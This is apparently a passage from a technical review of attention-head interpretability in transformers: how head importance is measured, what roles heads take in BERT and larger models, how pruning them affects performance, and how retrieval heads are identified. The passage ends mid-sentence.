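The importance scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's top prediction. If a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of neurons $u$ in the layer below, each of them receives a part of its relevance $R_v$ in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_u = \sum_v \frac{w_{uv}\,u}{\sum_{u'} w_{u'v}\,u'}\; R_v$$

If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a sum, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. To get the relevance of a head, Voita and colleagues add up the relevance of the numbers in its result vector, divide by the total for all heads in the layer, and average over all the words the model generates for a set of test sentences. Because of the division, the scores rank heads within a layer but do not show which layers matter most. The method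 also ignores the network's nonlinear activation functions, so it is an approximation.

Voita and colleagues compared relevance with confidence, which they define as a head's largest attention weight averaged over tokens (again excluding the end-of-sentence marker). The two measures agreed reasonably well. The one clear exception was the rare-word head, which had by far the highest relevance in the first layer but low confidence. This is possible because relevance depends on the vector a head produces, while confidence depends only on its weights.

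Looking for important heads by picking the sharpest ones would therefore miss the rare-word head, and so would taking the maximum weight across heads. Even where the head does show up in an averaged map, a reader could mistake it for an attention sink, because many tokens attending to one rare word also produce a bright column.

### Grammar and separators in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) similarly analyzed the 144 heads in BERT. BERT had been trained on plain text to guess hidden words and judge whether one passage follows another. They treated each head as a simple classifier that links every word to the other word it attends to most, and compared these links with linguists' annotations of newspaper sentences. The baseline again picks the word at a fixed relative position.

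| Relation | Best head (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Two nouns in a compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The first three relations each have their own head. No single head does well across all relations, so replacing the average with one well-chosen head would miss most of the grammatical relations. The 0.2-point margin for noun compounds means little, since the table lists the best of 144 heads. Another head links mentions of the same person or thing fairly well, picking a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that picks the nearest mention with the same main word.

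Clark and colleagues then learned how to combine the heads. Their first formula gives each head two fixed coefficients, one per direction of attention:

$$p(i \mid j) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_{h} w_h\, a^h_{ij} + u_h\, a^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $j$ depends grammatically on word $i$. With coefficients fitted to annotated sentences, the formula found the right word 61% of the time. Ranking candidates by the attention word $j$ gives them in a head-averaged map is the special case in which all $u_h$ are equal and positive and all $w_h$ are zero. Clark and colleagues did not test this case. In a second version, the coefficients depend on the two words involved, so the determiner head can have the most weight for "the" and "cat" but not for a verb and its object. This raised accuracy to 77%. The same version reached only 30% with attention from a BERT whose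 layers were untrained, so the words alone do not explain the gain. Even the best fixed coefficients therefore miss useful information, because the right head depends on the pair of words. These results do not show whether BERT itself uses the grammatical information in its attention tables.

Much of BERT's attention follows no grammatical rule. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it goes to the separator, a marker that ends each passage. The separator occurs twice in a text of about 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues propose that a head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for instance, most words other than nouns attend to the separator. The separator collects little information about the passage for other heads to read, because more than 90% of the attention at its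 own position goes to the separators themselves.

Gradients measure how much a small change in an attention weight would change BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to the separator token are very small. An averaged map of these layers would rank the separator highest for most words, even though slightly more or less attention to it hardly changes the error. Gradients only describe small changes, so they do not show what would happen if the separator were missing.

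Clark and colleagues also found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention weights. They measured the distance between heads with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy gap from the previous section computed for one pair of heads. When distances within a layer are small, averaging that layer's heads changes the weights less than averaging all the heads in the model, though shared attention to separators could explain part of the similarity.

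### Newer and larger models

Clear roles are harder to find in a larger language model. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, mainly the marker at the start of the text and its first newline. Oskin sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to a nearby band of tokens or to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Only one head came close to performing a single operation, while 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the most common operation received 23% of the attention. After Oskin merged the twelve operations into four broad families, 191 heads attended almost purely to nearby tokens.

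The contrast with the 2019 results comes partly from the method. Voita's and Clark's tests check only which token gets the largest weight, while Oskin counts all the weight outside the sinks. A head can put its largest weight on the previous token every time and still spread most of its attention over other tokens. But the positional heads in the translation encoders put over 0.8 on one token, so they would have looked specialized by Oskin's count too. The longer texts and the different type of model probably also contribute to the contrast.

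Oskin nevertheless found a few heads in Mistral-7B whose attention helps to predict the next word by a simple rule, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that the head attends to and copies what came after it. Oskin selected 16 such heads separately on each half of the novels. Thirteen heads appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22, and Oskin identifies them with the retrieval heads of earlier work. Choosing the occurrence by the summed attention of all heads, which gives the same ranking as averaging, recovered only part of the benefit, so a head-averaged map did worse here than a small selection of heads. If only those 13 heads connected two tokens, averaging all 1,024 would cut the contrast to 13/1024, or about 1/79, against a background that the heads share, and to 13/32, or about 0.4, against independent noise.

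According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), most heads in Google's language model Gemma-3-4B either attend to the first token or show a diagonal pattern. The patterns stay largely the same across inputs, which suggests that they are fixed traits of the heads. These observations come from a qualitative reading of plots. One hypothesis is that diagonal patterns also serve to dump unneeded attention.

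Researchers are still finding new types of attention heads. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) adds heads that test whether a token has already appeared. It first included a head in layer 3 of GPT-2 in this group, then reclassified it as one that attends to the beginning of the text, so labels based on a few patterns may need to change after closer study.

### Specialization in what heads write

Attention tables cannot show every kind of specialization, because two heads with identical attention weights can still pass on different information through their value-output maps. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) therefore collected the vectors each head adds to the model over many prompts. They approximated these vectors with a small number of directions from the model's final matrix, which has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Their algorithm picks one direction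 at a time, choosing whichever best matches what the previous choices left unexplained.

On a set of trivia questions, the top tokens for one head in layer 18 of Mistral-7B included "Soviet", "Obama" and "Clinton". The top tokens for another head, in layer 25, were names of months. To find the heads for a chosen concept, such as countries, Basile and colleagues use only the directions that correspond to words for that concept, and rank heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those directions explain.

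They then tested the ranking by flipping the sign of the top heads' outputs. With eight heads flipped, 0.8% of the total, Mistral-7B got noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Flipping random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. In a similar test on prompts designed to provoke offensive answers, flipping 32 heads reduced the number of toxic answers to 49% of the original, while flipping random heads reduced it to 95%.

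The method also worked on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Flipping 16 heads for colors changed the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Related tasks shared heads. The heads selected for two sets of digit images overlapped, and flipping the digit heads also made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) likewise reports that each of eight functions needed for reasoning relies on only a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and checks this by masking them.

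Keeping the heads' attention tables separate instead of averaging them therefore still leaves out some information. A color head and a number head may attend to the same image patch, and both the separate tables and their mean would show only attention to that patch.

### Where heads agree

Heads that differ in function can still attend to largely the same tokens. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 8,000 tokens with a planted fact to retrieve. For each pair of heads $g$ and $h$ in a layer, they took the 1,024 tokens with the highest weights in $g$ and added up the attention that $h$ gives to them:

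$$\text{overlap}(g,h) = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top}_{1024}(g)} a^h_j$$

The overlap between heads was very high in all layers except the first, where attention is spread widely. Heads that shared only a sink could also score high, so Wang and colleagues removed the sinks and rescaled the remaining weights, and the overlap was still substantial. They also ranked the tokens by their average weight over all heads, and this ranking was close to those of individual heads. The heads differed in sparsity, meaning how far down the ranking their attention reaches. Some attend only to the first few tokens, while others give noticeable weight to many more.

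Wang and colleagues used this to process long prompts faster. They averaged the queries and keys of several heads into a proxy head, which selects the blocks of text worth attending to. Each real head then gets its own number of blocks and computes its own weights within them. One proxy head was enough for all 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model skipped 69% of the blocks and scored 90.2 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 89.5 for full attention. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxy heads, and the 70B version of Llama lost almost three points with one.

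This is the best evidence here for averaging, but it supports only a limited use. The top 1,024 tokens make up an eighth of the text, so heads can share that eighth and still give the most weight to different tokens within it. The method also lets each head set its own final weights. An average can therefore narrow a long text down to a set of candidates, but it doesn't reliably show which of them a given head uses. The evidence of overlap comes from a single retrieval task, which may produce more overlap than ordinary text.

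### Heads with several jobs and jobs with several heads

Choosing or weighting heads assumes that each head has one function. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by examining heads in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. Earlier work had described one head as measuring line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviors. Even these three behaviors don't fully describe the head, because it attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

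No single coefficient fits such a head. A coefficient that suits a question about dates might be wrong for a task about formatting, so importance scores from one task don't necessarily carry over to another. By contrast, Luger and colleagues' best guess is that a second head, known for picking answers in multiple-choice questions, has one general job, which is to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant.

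A third head shows that the visible tokens can be misleading. When Luger and colleagues gave the model sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one city from elsewhere, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Someone reading the attention table would probably dismiss the link to "a" as noise, even though that position held relevant information.

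Several heads may also share one job. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence for this, which they call attention superposition, in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a replacement for an attention layer that splits the layer's work into 100,000 features, each meant to capture one kind of information the layer moves. Each feature has its own combination of the original heads' weights, and the coefficients can be negative. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

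If functions are spread across heads in this way, each function needs its own coefficients, which neither a plain average nor a choice of single heads provides. The evidence is tentative. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments presented at a lab meeting. A replacement that works better with combined heads also does not prove that the original model combines them. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, wrote that they still had no confirmed example of such spreading in a real language model.

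### Patterns the model may not depend on

Even a head that passes a strict test may have little influence on the output. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) examined four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects, which an earlier study had found with Voita and colleagues' test. They used 48 sentence beginnings such as "The flower by the bed is", where the next word can fit either the true subject ("blooming") or the other noun ("made"). At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the other noun.

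The model's preference fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 matches a sentence with only the true subject and 0 matches one with only the other noun. The model still favored the true subject. If the four heads determined the subject, the preference should have dropped below 0.5.

Timkey and Linzen repeatedly resampled the sentences and compared the four subject heads with random sets of four other heads, with mixed results. On the paired continuations, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the comparisons, above the 5% limit that Timkey and Linzen had set for calling the subject heads special. On a measure that covers all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, within the limit.

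The intervention changed only four of the model's 144 heads, so other heads may carry the same information about the subject. Timkey and Linzen also suggest that the four heads may have mattered earlier in training and kept their pattern afterwards. They could not check this, because intermediate versions of GPT-2 are not public. Their sentences cover only one English construction, and the result may not hold for other models. For instance, when Voita and colleagues pruned heads from the translation encoders, the syntactic heads were among the last removed.

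## What happens when heads are pruned

Removing a head and measuring how well the model still performs is a direct test of whether the model needs that head. Two 2019 studies did this and found that trained transformers can work without many of their heads. These results alone don't show that a few heads contribute most of the performance, because the studies removed very different fractions of heads, and a model can also work without many heads if they duplicate one another. People often cite the studies as evidence for that claim, which, if true, would make a uniform average a poor summary.

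### Closing heads during further training

Voita and colleagues gave each head in their translation encoders a gate, a number $g_h$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's result vector before the layer adds up the heads:

$$\sum_{h} g_h\, r^h_i\, W^h_O$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Each gate has the same value for every sentence. Training follows gradients in small steps, so it can't learn to close gates from a direct penalty on the number of open ones. That number has no useful gradient because it stays constant until a gate reaches exactly 0, and then drops by one.

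Voita and colleagues solved this by making the gates random during training. For every batch of sentences, the model draws each gate's value from a distribution with adjustable parameters $\phi_h$. The distribution starts out as a smooth one between 0 and 1. They stretch it slightly beyond both ends, then move everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1. Each gate now has some probability of being exactly 0, and this probability changes smoothly with the parameters. The penalty is the expected number of open gates:

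$$L_C(\phi) = \sum_{h} \big(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\big)$$

Training minimizes the translation error plus $\lambda L_C(\phi)$, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The gates ended up almost always open or almost always closed, so after training each one can be fixed at 1 or 0, which leaves an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

Voita and colleagues added the gates to a fully trained model and continued to train the encoder, but froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the closed heads. On the WMT data for English–Russian, ten of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, the encoder lost only 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. Because this encoder has six layers, at least two of them had no heads left and no longer moved any information between tokens.

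With 17 heads left, the subtitle encoder still had heads for all the roles that Voita and colleagues had identified (positional, syntactic and rare-word). With fewer heads, some roles moved to the remaining ones. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. The heads left after heavy pruning are therefore an imperfect guide to the original model, because further training may have given them roles that other heads used to have.

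In another experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the translation model: 48 in the encoder, 48 that connect the decoder's own tokens, and 48 that connect the decoder to the source sentence. On WMT, the model matched its original BLEU score with 75 heads and scored 0.24 lower with 58. Pruning removed the encoder heads first and was most likely to keep the heads that connect the decoder to the source sentence.

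They also trained models with the same reduced sets of heads from a random start. The smallest WMT version, with 26 heads, scored 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model of the same shape. Extra heads therefore seem to help a model learn, even if the trained model can run without them.

### Switching heads off in a finished model

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, masked heads without retraining the models. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, normally 1, and switched the head off by setting $\xi_h$ to 0. They tested a large English–French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer and a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

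"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first masked a translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only eight had a statistically significant effect on the BLEU score, and masking four of those raised it. The largest drop from masking a single head was 0.53 points, from a base score of 36.05.

Next, Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer at a time and masked the others in that layer. BERT's accuracy did not fall significantly for any layer, and the translation model also performed well for most layers. The main exception was the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. This figure understates the loss, because they picked the head on the same sentences they used to measure it. When they picked the head on one test set and measured the loss on another, it was 18.89 BLEU.

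To remove heads from the whole model, they needed a ranking, since nobody can try every combination. Their importance score is the average size of the gradient of the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,o_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

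Here $x$ is a training example and $o_h(x)$ is the vector that the head adds to the layer's output. The score is high if this vector is long and points in a direction that affects the error, so it depends on the value-output map. The absolute value stops examples in which the head helps from cancelling examples in which it hurts. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass per example. Michel and colleagues then rescale the score within each layer.

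The score is a gradient, so it only approximates the effect of removing a head completely. It is also computed for each head with all the others active. Even so, ranking heads by this score worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of masking each one alone.

Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss in performance, but performance dropped sharply after that. The limit also varied by task. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads on a sentiment task and about 50% on two others.

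Some heads become more important than others during training. In a smaller German–English model, pruning during the first two epochs (passes through the training data) lowered the score in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, the model kept 85–90% of its unpruned score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

### Why the fractions differ

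Voita's figures of 79% and 92% cover only encoder heads, while Michel's 20% covers all attention in the translation model, including the sensitive heads that attend to the source sentence. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all the heads, they could remove 60% of them with a loss of 0.24 BLEU. That share is smaller than in the encoder alone but still three times Michel's.

With 20% of its encoder heads left, Michel's model scored around 30 BLEU, a loss of about six points. Voita's WMT encoder lost 0.15 BLEU with 21% of its heads left. The models and languages differ, but further training probably explains much of the difference, because it let the rest of Voita's encoder adjust to the missing heads.

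*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) compares five ways of pruning BERT models, keeping the same number of heads with each. With all 384 heads, the large BERT model reaches 86.5% accuracy on the sentence-inference task that Michel and colleagues also used. With about 46% of the heads left, the three methods that train the remaining weights scored between 85.4% and 85.9%, and the two that do not scored 83.9% and 85.4%. With about 15% left, the first three still scored between 83.3% and 84.5%, while the other two fell to 57.8% and 48.8%.

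Further training does not guarantee that a pruned model keeps its accuracy. On a five-class sentiment task, one of the methods that train the weights averaged 32.2% with 15% of the heads left, compared with 56.8% for the full model, and its results varied widely between runs. The methods also choose different heads, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training.

The effect of pruning can depend heavily on which heads are removed. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) froze the weights of GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1,200 heads, and trained only gates that could close individual heads. The training objective penalizes open gates, and penalizes prediction errors only if they exceed those of the original model. The gates closed 729 heads (61%). On Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) improved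 from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random raised it to an average of 146.82 over five attempts.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates together, so each gate could adjust to which other heads were already closed. Michel's ranking doesn't use this information, which may be why it reaches its limit earlier. But they trained the gates on other text from the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from adapting the model to this kind of text. The improvement doesn't mean that the 729 heads were harmful in general.

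### Pruning in 2026

Recent work has extended pruning to larger language models and to image models. The table lists some of these results alongside those from 2019. The losses are not on a common scale, and each fraction applies only to the model and task in its row.

| Study | Model and test | Removed | Other weights trained further? | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Translation encoder, WMT | 38 of 48 heads | Yes, in the encoder | Loss of 0.15 BLEU |
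| Michel and colleagues | Whole translation model | About 20% of heads | No | No noticeable loss |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT, sentence inference | About 40% of heads | No | No noticeable loss |
| Livertovsky and colleagues | Large BERT, sentence inference | About 85% of heads | Yes | 86.5% to 84.0% accuracy |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | GPT-2-XL, Wikipedia text | 729 of 1,200 heads | No | 10.08 to 9.16 perplexity |
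| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-6.9B, Wikipedia text | 374 of 1,024 heads | No | 6.90 to 6.73 perplexity |

In the image models, most of the adjustment happened outside the heads. Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, pruned two vision transformers trained with DINOv2. Their method starts with a soft mask whose values add up to the number of heads they want to keep, then sharpens it during training until each head is either kept or removed. The larger model, with 144 heads, classified 84.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. It reached 80.6% with 24 heads and 73.0% with six.

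In all the ImageNet experiments, Książek and colleagues froze the heads' weights and trained the rest of the network, because adjusting the heads usually made results worse. The surviving heads' attention could still change, because their inputs came from layers that had changed.

Many recent language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values to save memory. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, therefore remove whole groups. They mask each group in turn, measure the perplexity, delete the groups whose absence does the least damage, and repeat. Each head in a group still has its own attention table, so the results don't show which tables within a group matter.

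Their scores do not measure the effect of losing heads alone either, because the feed-forward networks were pruned too. With half of the parameters removed, the perplexity of Qwen3-14B on Wikipedia text rose from 8.64 to 18.19, but we can't tell how much of that increase came from pruning heads.

Single heads can still be masked in such models by setting their block of the output matrix to zero. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* does this without training the remaining weights, starting with the heads that attend most to the first token. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1% for Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B.

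At 25% pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. A rival method, which prunes based on the size of weights and activations, kept perplexity at 10.75 but lowered accuracy to 57.2%. Which parts of a model seem dispensable can therefore depend on whether one measures perplexity or accuracy.

### A specialized few or many substitutes

Suppose the model needs one piece of information from a layer with eight heads. One head might supply it while the other seven do nothing useful, or all eight might supply it, so that any one would be enough. In both cases, a pruning method can remove seven heads without hurting performance, so the fraction of heads removed does not alone show whether the remaining head was specialized or interchangeable with the others.

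Masking heads one at a time helps show whether one head performs a function or all eight do. Masking a head lowers performance if only that head performs the function, but has no effect if the other seven do too. In the encoder that Michel et al. tested, 88 of the 96 heads had no significant effect when masked alone. Some of those heads may contribute nothing, and others may perform a function that other heads can also perform.

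Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, found better evidence that heads can substitute for one another. They studied 64 heads in a model that summarizes news articles, half in the encoder and half in the decoder's attention to the article. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written summaries. Masking any single head had no significant effect on the scores, except for the one head trained separately to copy words from the article.

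They then used Voita's method to prune 34 of the 64 heads, and the ROUGE-1 score barely fell, from 38.76 to 38.67. When they masked the remaining heads one at a time, masking any one of six now caused a significant drop. These six heads had become more important after the pruning, as one would expect if the pruned heads had been substitutes for them. Further training may also have made the model rely on them more, so this doesn't prove that the heads were interchangeable from the start.

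A head could be pruned even if it had a clear specialization. One decoder head attended to place names, which seems useful for summarizing news, but the method pruned it. A second model with a different random initialization never developed such a head and scored about the same. All the heads that attended to neighboring positions survived, and they made up almost half of the remaining heads.

Baan and colleagues also trained a version with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Its heads looked more specialized, and masking any one of nine of them caused a significant drop. The method still pruned 43 of the 64 heads, though one would expect fewer to be dispensable in such a model, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.51 to 38.45.

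Pruning removed most of the syntactic and semantic heads and left mainly positional ones. The strongest syntactic head left in the encoder attended almost exclusively to the word "the". This limits Voita's conclusion that specialized heads are the last to be pruned. It held for grammatical relations in translation, but in Baan's summarization model only the positional heads were consistently hard to remove. The two studies also define syntactic heads differently, since Voita tests whether a head links related words, while Baan measures whether it attends more to certain parts of speech.

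If many heads are interchangeable, different pruning methods should be able to keep different heads and still get similar results. Livertovsky and colleagues looked at this in the smaller BERT, which has 144 heads. Their method groups heads with similar attention tables and keeps the head in each group with the highest gradient-based importance. On the five-class sentiment task, they compared the heads it kept with those kept by the strongest competing method.

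In a representative run, both methods kept 69 of the 144 heads, and 36 of those were the same. Two random selections of 69 heads would share about 33 on average ($69^2/144$), so the overlap was barely above chance. The methods still had similar average accuracy, 52.7% and 51.0%, compared with 53.6% for the full model. When each method kept 26 heads, they shared 11, compared with about five expected by chance, and accuracy was 51.0% and 48.4%.

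This model therefore seems to work with many different halves of its heads once the other weights have adjusted. Under heavier pruning, the methods agree well above chance, which suggests that a smaller core of heads is harder to replace. The random removals in GPT-2-XL show that the choice of heads is not as free when a model's weights stay frozen. Redundancy and specialization can exist in the same model, and further training determines how far one head can take over from another.

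Even masking heads that seem important often does little damage. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports that masking the six heads with the most influence on a classifier's positive decisions lowered its F1 score by only 0.014. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) masked heads that help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. In a model with 410 million parameters, this had a small effect on average across layers and none in the layer that performed best. Both studies suggest that the effects are small because heads have overlapping functions.

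### Whether a prunable head should count for nothing in a map

In a head-averaged map of Voita's full WMT encoder, the 38 prunable heads contribute 79% of the total weight. The pruning result shows only that the encoder can be trained to work without these heads. They may still have contributed to the original model, so averaging only the other ten could leave out attention that the model used.

Zero is a good weight for idle heads when averaging attention across heads. In *Garbage Attention*, masking a single head that attends mostly to the first token hardly changed the accuracy of three language models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) calls such heads "dormant" rather than redundant, because further training can make them useful again. It also attributes the small effect of removing them to their near-zero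 contribution. Both descriptions support leaving these heads out of a map of the model as it is now, which also removes false links to the first token.

Weighting heads by the effect of removing each one can fail when heads are replaceable. Suppose four of eight heads each give token $j$ a weight of 0.8 and pass on the same information from it, while the other four ignore $j$. Masking any one of the four changes nothing, so coefficients based on single removals would be zero for all eight heads, and the combined attention map would be empty. The plain mean gives $j$ a weight of 0.4, which keeps the link visible. Averaging does little harm here because half of the heads carry the signal.

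Pruning the layer down to one of the four heads would also preserve the link. But heads that can substitute for one another can read the same information from different tokens. If an earlier layer had copied the information to another token $k$, and one of the four heads read it there, pruning might keep only that head. A map based on the surviving head would then show attention to $k$ but not $j$, although most of the useful heads in the original model read $j$.

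*MJev-Spatial* (2026) describes a model that chooses between candidate answers by averaging the scores of 16 heads, which are active but replaceable. Removing any one head changed the results on classification benchmarks by at most 0.20 points, but no head met the preset criteria for having almost no effect on scores, predictions and the total response. The heads mostly favor the same candidates and differ in how strongly they respond, so averaging them equally makes sense, and the final model keeps all 16.

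A head that is dispensable on one test can also be active in something that test does not measure. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro collected 5,540 passages from GPT-2-XL's training data that the model could recite, meaning that when given 32 tokens, it produced exactly the next 32. After they removed the 729 heads, it could recite only 473 of the passages, a drop of 91.5%, even though its perplexity on Wikipedia text had improved. The gates also selected different heads when trained on a different benchmark.

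Setting those 729 heads to zero could therefore remove links that help explain why the original model recited a passage. The result does not prove that these particular heads stored or retrieved the passages, since removing random heads also prevented most recitation, although it badly damaged the model's predictions.

Pruning also changes the attention tables of the remaining heads, so they cannot replace those of the original model. On the memorized passages, the entropies of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads added up to 1,528 before pruning. Afterwards, the entropies of the 471 remaining heads added up to 1,664. Entropy cannot be negative, so the remaining heads must have spread their attention more widely overall after pruning, although their own weights had not changed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suspect that the missing heads change the vectors that later layers receive, but they did not test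 this.

Pruning scores also average over many texts, while an attention map usually describes one. A head that matters in one sentence out of a hundred may have almost no effect on a BLEU score and still provide a link the model needs in that sentence. Giving a head zero weight in a particular map would therefore require evidence from masking it in the original model on that same text, both alone and together with the other heads likely to compensate for it.

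## Whether the important heads are always the same

A weighted attention map replaces the uniform average with $\tilde a_{ij} = \sum_h w_h\, a^h_{ij}$, where the coefficients $w_h$ add up to 1. If the same heads mattered for every text and every task, researchers could measure their importance once per model and reuse the coefficients. Experiments on generative language models only partly support this assumption. A small set of heads is mainly responsible for finding facts in long texts, and this set stays much the same when developers train a model further. But other tasks depend on other heads, and the ranking also changes with the wording of the text and how researchers measure importance.

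### Heads that copy from the prompt

The best candidates for a fixed set are the retrieval heads that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) described in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight at that step falls on the same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is

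$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with three needles, 20 text lengths and ten positions in the text.

They call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. In models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen), 3% to 6% of the heads qualified, while 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still detects retrieval heads by this kind of copying.

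To test whether the models depend on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

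The same heads remain important after further training. A base model's retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those of versions that developers later adapted to longer texts or to chat. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which is unsurprising because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Coefficients might therefore carry over from a base model to its chat version, but not from Llama to Qwen.

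The behavior of these heads varies more from text to text. In one Llama 2 model, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, some to "eating a sandwich" and others to "in Dolores park". When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest heads, the model often gave part of the answer, such as the sandwich but not the park.

The importance of retrieval heads also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning. On exam questions, school mathematics and multi-step questions, masking these heads made little difference when Mistral-7B gave only the final answer. Masking them clearly hurt its performance when it wrote out its reasoning, because it then had to keep referring back to the question. The appropriate head weights for the same question can therefore differ with the instructions that come with it.

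Giving retrieval heads a fixed high weight also causes a problem when retrieval fails. When the model did not find the needle and made up an answer, these heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, a typical attention sink. A map that always weights them heavily would rank that token near the top.

### Swapping in a head's output from another text

Masking a head removes everything it contributes, including signals unrelated to the question. Tan, Chen and colleagues (*HydraHead*, 2026) used a narrower intervention called activation patching, which replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces on a slightly different text. They wanted to give most heads of Qwen3-1.7B a form of attention that takes less computation, so they had to find out which heads needed the ordinary form.

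They started with pairs of prompts that differ only in the hidden fact. One prompt, $x$, might contain a certain number, and the other, $x'$, a different number of the same length. The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the correct number and for the other one, with more weight on the first tokens of the answer. The model then processes $x$ again, but with the output $O_h$ of one head taken from the run on $x'$. The importance of that head is

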